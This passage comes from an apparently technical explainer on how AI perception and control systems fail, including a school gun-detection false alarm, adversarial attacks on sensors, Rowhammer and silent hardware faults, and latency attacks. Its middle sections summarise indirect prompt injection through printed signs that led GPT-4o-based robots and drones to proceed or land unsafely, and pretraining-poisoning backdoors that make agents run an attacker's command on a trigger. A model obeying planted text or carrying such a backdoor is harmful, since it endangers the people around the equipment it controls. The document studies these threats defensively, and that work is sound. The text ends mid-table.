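Officers, many with guns drawn, then ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit. CBS News' later article *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the times the district gave contradict that order.

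People corrected the wrong output after about two minutes, but the principal missed the correction, and that created the danger. The alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, although most needed it only for information. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. The inspector general found that a user who does this on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation, and the principal reported noticing it only after police had cleared the grounds. The principal also went to the school's police officer instead of the central safety office, which knew that the alert was closed. By the time patrol officers heard of it, the report had changed from a possible gun in a picture to a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students' lawsuit alleges the officers had the picture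 and did not review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The cancellation came as another text message and did not reach the principal at the right moment. It would have done so if it had replaced the picture behind the original link.

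The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to ask humans to look. Omnilert defends sending anything that could be a gun for review, arguing that missing a real one is the worst outcome. That policy makes sense only if false alerts stay harmless. The Baltimore Banner reports thousands of alerts since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawyer puts the county's false alerts at 12 a day. That would be only about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, but people still have to handle all of them. Greater sensitivity also doesn't help when the cameras can't see the gun. In January 2025, the same product failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School.

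### Deceiving cameras, lidar and satellite positioning

An attacker can create misleading inputs. Printed patterns or projected light can make a camera-based detector miss an object, invent one or put it in the wrong place. False laser returns can do much the same to lidar. Forged satellite signals can gradually draw a vehicle's calculated position away from its true one. Some of these attacks only slow perception down, which makes the output late instead of wrong. Such attacks can cause collisions, needless braking or lane departures. Zhang and colleagues note that satellite attacks are often accurate only to within metres. That can still be enough to move a car out of its lane, because a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

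Most experiments test only the detector, and deceiving a detector often has no effect on the vehicle. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs on four production car models from leading US brands. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52% when an attack built on one detector was used against another. On the production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, method and car had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The tests measured whether the car recognised the sign, not whether it braked.

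A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker must then succeed every time the car could detect it. If an attack works on 90% of frames and the car gets 20 independent chances, the attack hides the sign on only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign, because one success is enough. A fake that fools the system in 10% of frames would register on 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of approaches. Consecutive frames are similar, so the chances aren't fully independent and both effects are weaker in practice, but a designer who adds memory to prevent missed signs should still expect false ones to last longer.

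Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, can compensate for errors in a similar way. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still show the person. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with fusion. Some attacks target fusion itself, either by deceiving camera and lidar together or by exploiting moments when the system relies mostly on one sensor.

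Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues trace what happens when false lidar returns imitate a vehicle ahead. Placing such a ghost within five metres of a car with modern lidar is difficult, so an attacker can rarely trigger emergency braking directly. A ghost farther away that seems to move is more feasible. If the tracking software accepts it, the prediction software may forecast that it will enter the car's path, and the planner then brakes hard to avoid a collision that would not have happened. The analysis is mostly reasoning from published attacks, with small experiments for some of the attack routes.

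Camera drones that follow a person have fewer of these safeguards. Many judge distance by the size of the person in the image, and fly closer when the person appears to shrink. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking software lock onto a small part of it. They then flew three commercial drones ten times each while the person the drones were following held the umbrella.

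| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60%, within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

The researchers showed that nine metres is close enough to catch a drone with a net gun. With only ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. An analyst can still learn more from the experiment than from a detector's error rate, because each flight included the drone's reaction to the error.

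The paper's 100% success rates deserve less weight. They come from a drone that the researchers built themselves, using tracking models whose inner workings they knew. For safety, a person carried this drone forward until the tracked box returned to its original size. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began inside the 9-metre capture range. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on all three commercial drones, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini avoided crashing because it has extra checks on the tracker's state. Such checks can also give false alarms in unfamiliar scenes. In recorded videos, a consistency check did so for 66% of ordinary umbrellas.

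### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Some newer robots use a model that interprets both images and text and gives its decisions in words, such as "stop" or "proceed". Text in the robot's surroundings can also mislead this kind of model. The model processes that text through the same network as the owner's instructions, so it may treat a sentence on a wall as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

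Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested the effect of printed signs on a robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked directly in its path, so the correct command was to stop. They photographed the scene with the robot's camera under varying light, with and without signs that told it to go ahead. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly commanded the robot to proceed for about 4% of the photos. With a sign on the parked vehicle it did so for 88%, and with a sign to the side for 93%. InternVL, an openly available model, did so for 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. These are rates of wrong commands, not collisions, and both models are now old.

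The same team also simulated a complete flight in which a drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The high success rates came from signs that the researchers had optimised, and ordinary signs did not always work. In two street scenes, a driving system built on GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to continue.

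GPT-4o's written explanations show that it correctly described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a crash, but gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. A simple distance sensor that could block forward motion would have prevented the collision regardless of the sign. A second camera would not have helped, because the model had already identified the obstacle.

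An agent that reads documents before operating equipment could fail in the same way. For example, if an agent reads maintenance notes before setting a plant's valves, a sentence planted in a note could lead it to close a cooling valve. The controller would receive a properly formatted command from an authorised source. The reactor would heat up as it would after any other wrong command, and the operators would have the same ten minutes to notice.

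Filtering out all text is a poor remedy for a road vehicle, because the vehicle has to obey a road worker's handheld sign. Burbano and colleagues also point out that checking who gave an instruction works only where the trusted people are known, so it doesn't work on public streets. In a plant, the staff are known, so engineers can require that a change to a cooling valve come from an identified operator and never from text the agent has read.

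## Tracing wrong outputs to corrupted data, weights, hardware or updates

A detector can also miss a pedestrian in a clear, ordinary picture because of a fault inside the system. If the car recorded the picture, an investigator can replay it on a second computer with a clean copy of the same software. If the copy finds the pedestrian, the investigator suspects the first computer's memory, processor or stored files. If the copy also misses the pedestrian, the investigator tries the previous release. If that release finds the pedestrian, the update probably caused the error. If both releases miss the pedestrian, the cause is probably the training data or a change in the world since training. The replay isn't conclusive, because some faulty chips give wrong answers only occasionally.

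### Poisoned and mislabelled training data

Training data can be wrong without any attacker. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, but consistent ones don't. If the labelling instructions tell staff to mark people on electric scooters as vehicles, the detector learns to do the same. The test labels usually follow the same instructions, so the detector scores well for repeating the mistake.

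Poisoners add such errors on purpose, and they need little material. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, a team at New York University planted false medical articles in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took 2,000 planted articles and raised harmful content by 4.8%. If that increase is relative, the poisoned model would give about 105 harmful answers for every 100 from a clean model, a difference a hospital would hardly notice in daily use.

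Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models either, probably because their questions cover all of medicine while the poison affects only a few topics. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that poisoned models also scored close to clean ones on three standard benchmarks when the poisoned data was introduced during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on specialised data. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores alone can't be the main evidence of safety. It adds that for tools that look up documents as they work, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing threat than poisoning.

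Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. However, gibberish is easy to produce and easy to spot, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

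*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and none of the data in later stages. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. The rate per try is lower, but an agent in daily use gets many tries. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Before the later training, poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

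The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens (word fragments), far more than the 420,000 Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still showed some effect when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, so the two results are not far apart.

An attacker still has to get the text into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on web pages would get in. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of pages would carry an attacker's comment into the training set. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones included, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible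 with automated commenting. For images, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of a collection of 400 million.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in a model with 65 million weights and under 15% in one with 709 million. The results may differ because the poisoned data trained the models to behave in different ways. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over its rival, which ordinary fine-tuning may overwrite. A backdoor responds to a trigger that the clean examples probably never contain, so fine-tuning on them does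 little to remove it.

### Tampered models from suppliers

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, so one altered file can reach all of them. Plant operators may never see the file, because the model arrives inside a camera or controller. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, warns that attackers can manipulate data, models and deployment software to bypass safety measures.

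An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need to poison any training text. The tampering can be just as hard to find, because the component will behave normally when a buyer tests it on ordinary inputs.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a network

Weights can also change after the model is installed. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and so can a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The damage depends on which bit flips.

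Many networks store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. The size of the weight is:

2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1024)

Take a weight of 0.09375, which is 2⁻⁴ × 1.5. Its exponent field holds 11 (01011 in binary) and its mantissa field holds 512.

| Bit that flips | Change in the field | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 512 becomes 513 | 0.09381 |
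| Highest mantissa bit | 512 becomes 0 | 0.0625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 11 becomes 27 | 6,144 |

The last flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With 1,000 inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.1, the total can't be much more than 100, and it is usually far smaller because positive and negative terms cancel. The damaged weight adds about 6,000, so the neuron's output depends almost entirely on one input. That output is far larger than the other inputs to the next layer, and by the last layer the scores have little relation to the picture.

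Nearly all the weights in a typical network are between −2 and 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Some bit flips have no effect, for instance when the input to the damaged weight is zero.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out this attack on real hardware. They used Rowhammer on the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), while it ran five well-known image classifiers. One flip in the highest exponent bit cut the average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%. The classifiers chose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would have scored 0.1%. Flips in the mantissa changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, but on average eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

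The attacker has to run programs on the victim's GPU, which is possible in a shared data centre but much harder in a car. Lin and colleagues also found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of the A6000's memory they tested, and none on two other GPUs. An accidental flip has only a one in 16 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair a single flip and detect a double one. It stopped this attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a much stronger version. With error correction turned off, it flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With error correction turned on, it still caused a double flip about once an hour. Each double flip crashed the GPU,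 and recovery in a data centre can take up to 20 minutes. The system then has a missing output instead of a wrong one, which is an improvement only if it has a fallback. The hardware also miscorrected a few triple flips, producing a different wrong value without raising an alarm.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

Even when the stored weights are correct, a processor can get the arithmetic wrong without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of randomly flipped bits. At one fault per thousand, a fleet of 10,000 cars with one such chip each would have about ten faulty chips.

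The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training there and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a job that uses 10,000 GPUs.

Other companies report similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of these failures, or about one every eight days. Google observes one every week or two in clusters of its own chips. All these rates are minimums, because each company can count only the corruption its checks detect.

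The ByteDance rate averages out to one incident per GPU in more than 200 years of continuous use, but the errors come from a few defective chips that miscalculate repeatedly. The average is therefore misleading for a single car or hospital scanner, which may have many errors or never have one, depending on whether its chip is defective.

Testing before installation finds only some of these chips. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests detected two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed an earlier screening, so their faults were probably harder to detect than most.

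The tests miss many faults because the resulting errors depend on the exact numbers in the calculation and don't appear every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later. A car's computer that works after a restart may therefore still be faulty.

Wrong results can also differ from the correct ones by more than a single flipped bit. One multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes gave a value near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that fewer than half of the resulting errors were single-bit flips.

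Both ByteDance studies cover training, where a miscalculation can end up in the weights and so in every copy of the model. A faulty chip in one car affects only that car, but nobody compares the chip's results with those of thousands of other processors.

### Faulty updates and drift

An update can make a system more dangerous while improving its overall test score. Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 people, 100 of them in wheelchairs. Before the update, it misses 100 people, including five in wheelchairs. After the update, it misses 80, including 15 in wheelchairs. Overall accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.2%, but the miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 5% to 15%.

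An update can cause wrong outputs without changing the model. If a new camera driver swaps the red and blue channels, the weights are the same ones that passed every test, but the images no longer match the training data. Investigators who check only whether the model changed will miss this, so they need a record of every component in each release.

Drift, the gradual shift that an ageing catalyst causes, can occur without any change to the software. CISA's guidance also lists changes in production as a cause. Suppose the reactor in the earlier example gives off 95 kW of heat, and its AI controller has learned that a half-open cooling valve removes 100 kW. Deposits in the pipes then reduce the cooling by 1 kW a month. After a year the half-open valve removes 88 kW, and 7 kW stays in the reactor. If the contents are roughly equivalent to two tonnes of water, they warm by 3 °C an hour and use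 up the 20 °C margin in less than seven hours.

A controller that also reacts to the measured temperature would avoid this by opening the valve further. But it would also hide the drift until the valve is fully open and there is no cooling left in reserve. Engineers can look for drift by tracking how far the valve has to open for the same load.

Retraining on recent data corrects drift, but it also gives poisoners a new opportunity, as with the attack detectors in industrial plants.

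### What the checks catch and miss

A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A digital signature identifies who approved a file. Neither shows that the original model worked well.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records for training data | Data from unknown or compromised sources | False comments on a reputable site; consistent labelling mistakes |
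| Signature on the model file | A file that someone replaced or altered after signing | Poison or defects already present at signing |
| Checksum of the weights | Any change since the developer recorded the checksum | Changes after the last check; wrong arithmetic |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flips, which it repairs, and double flips | Some triple flips; wrong arithmetic |
| Comparison with known cases | A collapse in accuracy; swapped colour channels | Backdoors; rare chip errors; drift, if the cases are old |
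| Staged rollout | Frequent faults in an update | Rare faults; slow drift |

Many systems compute the checksum only when they load the model, so they don't detect bits that flip later. Repeating the check is feasible for a small model, since reading 100 megabytes of weights at 10 gigabytes per second takes 10 milliseconds. The shuttle can tolerate a detector failure for at most 0.2 seconds, so its computer would have to repeat the check at least five times a second, which would take 5% of its time.

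A different checksum can test the arithmetic itself. Suppose a layer has the inputs 2 and 3. The first input has the weights 1 and 4, and the second has the weights 5 and 2. The outputs are 2×1 + 3×5 = 17 and 2×4 + 3×2 = 14, which add up to 31. The computer can get the same total by adding each input's weights first: 2×5 + 3×7 = 31. A fault can make the two totals differ, but rounding also makes them differ slightly, which can hide small faults or cause false alarms. Lei and colleagues avoided most of this rounding problem by adding up the totals at higher precision. Their system combines such sums with other checks and slowed training by 0.86%, but it missed at least one faulty GPU that other methods found.

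Software checks catch small errors less often. *TrainSDC* (2026) inserted faults while training two small language models. Its checks caught 63% of the faults in one model and 71% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. When a fault changed only ten numbers, the checks caught 41% to 43%.

Comparison with known cases means running stored inputs through the system and checking the answers. It would expose a flip like the ones in *GPUHammer* almost at once, since nearly every answer would be wrong. It would almost never reveal the rarest chip faults that Zheng and colleagues measured, which appeared about once in 100 million repetitions of a workload known to trigger them. At that rate, a run through 1,000 known cases would reveal the fault about once in 100,000 attempts. Old cases don't reveal drift either, because an unchanged model keeps giving the same answers to them. To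 detect drift, engineers need recent cases whose correct answers they have established independently.

A staged rollout sends an update to a few vehicles first, but a short trial can miss a rare error. Suppose an update causes a dangerous error on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the manufacturer tries it on 100 cars for a week. If each car drives 50 hours, the trial covers 5,000 hours, and the chance of the error occurring at least once is about 39%. If the manufacturer then sends the update to all 10,000 cars in its fleet, it can expect about 50 such errors every week. A six-week trial would raise the chance of the error occurring to 95%, but someone would still have to notice it. Probably nobody will notice if the detector misses a pedestrian and the car happens to pass at a safe distance.

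## Finding what makes outputs late

Replaying a recording on a second computer shows whether the answer was right, but a right answer can still arrive after its deadline. To explain a late output, an investigator needs to know when each stage of the software started and finished in each frame. If the delay recurs in every replay, something in the scene probably caused it. If the replay runs at normal speed, the cause is more likely a problem with the original computer, such as an overheated processor that slowed down or another program competing for memory. The replay should begin well before the late frame, because some stages carry work over from earlier frames.

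### Work that grows with the scene

In a crowded scene, an object detector can spend much of the extra time removing duplicate boxes, a step known as non-maximum suppression. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can't Slow me Down* that this step takes constant time up to a certain number of boxes, after which the quadratic growth described earlier begins. The calculation itself is the bottleneck on small embedded processors, but on desktop graphics processors (GPUs) the bottleneck is the transfer of data between the GPU and the main processor, so a GPU with more computing power helps less than its specifications suggest.

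The tracker comes next, following each object from frame to frame so that the planner can predict where the object is going. It compares every object it is already following (a track) with every new detection, so 20 tracks and 20 detections take 400 comparisons. It also keeps a track for a while after the object disappears, in case the object is only hidden, like a pedestrian behind a van. If it keeps lost tracks for 30 frames and the detector sends up to 500 boxes per frame, the list can in theory grow to 15,000 tracks.

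A language model takes longer to write a longer answer. A robot's planner that writes 100 tokens per second needs 0.2 seconds for a 20-token command and six seconds for a 600-token one. Designers often allow outputs this long. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

### Ordinary overload and latency attacks

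Outputs are often late for ordinary reasons, such as a crowd at a crossing. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software normally needs 100 milliseconds to process each, but a crowd raises this to 150. If the software puts waiting pictures in a queue, the slowdown becomes dangerous because the delay keeps growing. After ten seconds, the software has processed only 67 of 100 pictures and is 3.3 seconds behind. If it always skips to the newest picture, the same slowdown isn't dangerous, because each output arrives at most 250 milliseconds after its picture was taken.

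A latency attack can use a single input of ordinary size to cause far more internal work than usual, so limiting the number of requests doesn't stop it. The input can be an altered image, light projected onto a surface, a message from another car or a document that an agent reads. Attackers can also change the model itself. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, flipping 31 bits made a detector up to 20 times slower.

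A real crowd and a crowd of phantom objects load the computer in much the same way, but real objects tend to reappear where the tracker expects them. While developing a defence for trackers, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026, *TrackShield*) found that 55% of detections in a typical frame of normal footage matched an existing track, compared with 25% under attack.

Engineers can use records of normal driving to estimate how often crowds slow the software down and by how much. These records are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose the moment and give the software more work than any real street would. The longest processing time in the records is therefore not an upper limit.

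### How much slowing a deadline can absorb

When one stage slows down, the whole system slows by a smaller factor. Let T be the normal time from picture to output, f the share of T that the stage takes, and A the factor by which it slows. The other stages still take (1 − f)T and the slow stage now takes AfT, so the total is:

T × (1 + f(A − 1))

The output misses a deadline D only if this total exceeds D. Gu and colleagues rearrange this to find how much the stage must slow:

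A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

SlowTrack, an attack published in 2024, fills the tracker's list with phantom objects. Its developers reported that tracking became 453.8 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower. The share of time that tracking normally took was therefore:

f = (28.4 − 1)/(453.8 − 1) ≈ 0.0605, or about 6%

If the deadline is twice the normal time (D = 2T), the threshold is 1 + 1/0.0605 ≈ 17.5, so tracking can take 17 times as long as usual and the output will still be on time. If tracking made up half of the normal time, the threshold would be only 3. These results are approximate because they combine averages and assume that the stages run one after another and that only tracking slows down.

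*TrackShield* repeated the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43, and the whole pipeline became about 4.5 times slower. These figures imply that the pipeline normally takes about 40 milliseconds, 8% of it for tracking. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, tracking can slow by a factor of only about four, and the attack slowed it by about ten times that limit. Tracking's share of the time was similar in both studies, but the pipeline slowed much less in the second because the tracker slowed much less.

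### From a slow stage to a failed system

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slow stage makes the whole system fail. The formula includes two of them, the stage's share of the total time and whether it can slow down enough to use up the spare time before the deadline.

When a stage takes only a small share of the total time, even a huge increase in its work can be almost harmless. One attack raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Most stages also have a limit on how much they can slow. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, passes at most 25,000 candidate boxes to the filtering step, and the later YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000. Some newer detectors don't need the filtering step, but *TrackFlood* (2026) showed that attackers can overload the tracker instead. The detector's time stayed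 within 1% of normal. Slightly altering the images made the pipeline 9% to 47% slower, and it still met every 33-millisecond deadline. A much stronger alteration, tested with a different tracker, made the pipeline up to 13.5 times slower, and it missed every deadline.

Existing limits and timeouts can turn a late output into a missing one. When researchers added such protections to a chain of several models, an attack forced the operator to choose between processing 0.006 inputs per second instead of 0.578 and discarding 96.7% of the chain's data.

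Delays can also build up. In the Jetson test, the tracker's list grew from an average of 20.5 tracks to 1,678, and such a list shrinks only when the phantom tracks expire, some time after the attack ends. One late frame rarely matters, for the same reason that one missed detection rarely does. Engineers should therefore measure how many deadlines in a row the system misses and how long it takes to recover.

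If several users share a computer, the delay may affect someone else. Some cameras handle easy pictures themselves and send difficult ones to a shared cloud server. An attack that made more pictures look difficult multiplied the load on one such server by 2.16. Because the server was already near capacity, the slowest 1% of responses to other users took 2.3 to 12.8 times as long as before.

The last condition is how the system responds to a late result. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that slows down as soon as its perception falls behind might stop safely in many of those runs.

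### Why the published results disagree

The 95% figure comes from a simulation in which the attacker altered the camera images digitally. Members of the same team later tried to cause delays with a projector. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds under physical conditions, and a 97% success rate in simulators at causing failures such as collisions and missed stop signs. Under the same physical conditions, SlowTrack's delay was about nine times shorter, and the earlier attacks used for comparison caused no driving failures. SlowTrack's crash rate is therefore evidence about an attacker who can change the images inside the car, not about one at the roadside.

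Cooperative perception gives attackers another way in. Cars share sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects it can't see itself. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CP-FREEZER*, tested the effect of one compromised car whose messages made another car's software propose hundreds of false objects or more. They report a slowdown of over 90 times, to more than three seconds per frame, with a 100% success rate on a real vehicle's computer. They counted a frame as a success if it took more than 1.5 seconds. The detailed results for four perception methods are less uniform:

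| Method | Average time, RTX 2080 Super | Frames over 1.5 s | Average time, RTX 4090 | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 2.98 s | 99.6% | 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 4.08 s | 100% | 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 2.25 s | 96.9% | 1.04 s | 0.6% |

The vehicle's computer had the RTX 2080 Super, and only CoAlign matches the headline claim. With the faster RTX 4090, the success rate for the other three methods falls to about 1% or less. But the 1.5-second threshold makes the faster card look safer than it is, because the driverless shuttle in the earlier example could tolerate a total delay of only half a second. Even on the RTX 4090, three of the four methods take more than one second. The test also used simulator data, so no car was driving.

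Wang and colleagues then added an integrity safeguard that finds cars sending false data by running the perception software repeatedly. It restored most of the accuracy but made the loss of availability much worse, raising AttFusion's slowdown on the RTX 4090 from about 80 times to almost 780 times.

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) shares two authors with *CP-FREEZER* but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about attacks that overload the box-filtering step. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks using 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector. When the filtering ran on a GPU, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues point out that the GPU finding comes from timing the filter with artificial boxes, not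 from running every attack on every platform.

A large slowdown factor can exaggerate the danger of an attack. *Overload* (2023), one of the four attacks, reported a slowdown of about 13 times on a small Jetson NX computer. At that factor, the normal time of 16.4 milliseconds becomes about 213, which exceeds a budget of 100 milliseconds but not one of 500. The original tests of all four attacks also let the detector return up to 30,000 objects, when the usual setting is 300. Monteuuis and colleagues could not produce the claimed increases under realistic settings.

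The studies' findings differ partly because the attacks target different steps. Box filtering starts over with each frame and handles at most a fixed number of boxes. SlowTrack and SlowPerception mainly exploit the tracker, whose list of tracked objects grows from frame to frame, so the finding about filtering doesn't apply to them.

*CP-FREEZER* does attack box filtering, so its delays need another explanation. Its default settings let at most 1,000 boxes into the filter. If the software compares every pair, it makes about 500,000 comparisons in three seconds, or one every six microseconds. Monteuuis and colleagues found that filtering YOLOv5's 25,000 boxes could take about two seconds on an ordinary processor. That is about 312 million comparisons, or one every six nanoseconds. The cooperative software has the harder task of comparing boxes turned at any angle, but a thousandfold difference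 suggests that the public research code is also slow, so faster code might remove much of the danger.

SlowTrack's effect also depends on the computer. On the Jetson, the attacked pipeline took about 180 milliseconds, 140 more than normal. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in the extra 140 milliseconds, so the delay alone probably wouldn't cause crashes in 95% of runs. The phantom objects are a bigger problem than the delay on this computer, because they also ruin the tracker's output.

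### Limiting the work a stage accepts

A work budget limits how many boxes, tracks or tokens a stage accepts. It works equally well against crowded scenes and attacks, because nobody has to decide whether an input is malicious.

A limit on the number of objects has to come before the slow step. Monteuuis and colleagues reduced the number of objects a detector could return from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applies this limit after filtering, so the filter does as much work as before. The limit helps only the next stage, the tracker, whose list can still grow over many frames.

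*TrackShield* puts the limits inside the tracker, which matches tracks with detections in three rounds per frame. Gu and colleagues set the limits for each round slightly above the 99th percentile of counts in normal frames. In the Jetson test, these limits allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame. Without them, 1,678 tracks and 500 detections would need 839,000 comparisons. *TrackShield* also checks for unusual counts and, if they persist, deletes tracks that look like phantoms.

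Under attack, the undefended pipeline missed the 50-millisecond deadline on every frame. With the full defence, which added about one millisecond per frame, it missed 0.7% of deadlines. With the fixed limits alone, it still missed 79.6%. The average frame then took slightly over 50 milliseconds, partly because the tracker still had to store and update the tracks that the limits excluded.

A budget also doesn't shorten the stages that run before it. The researchers tried a similar defence on a tracker that recognises people by their appearance. It cut the tracking time under attack from 26.65 seconds to 10.94, but 10.85 of the remaining seconds went to recognising appearances, which happens before the limit applies. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

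### What the limits cost

*Can't Slow me Down* points out that too high a limit lets phantom objects through and too low a limit discards real objects in a crowd. In the *TrackFlood* tests, a limit that removed nearly all of the delay kept only 42% of one detector's genuine detections. *Can't Slow me Down* instead proposes training the detector to resist phantom objects. This raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum processing time.

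When there are too many detections, *TrackShield* keeps those with the highest confidence scores, so it can drop real people. If 30 people are at a crossing and the limit is 20, it drops the ten with the lowest scores, one of whom may be a child half hidden behind a parked car. Under attack, phantom detections with high scores can also push out real people.

The researchers measured the effect on 400 frames of street video containing 12,075 sightings of real people, where one person visible in ten frames counts as ten sightings:

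| Footage | Defence | Real sightings missed | False sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
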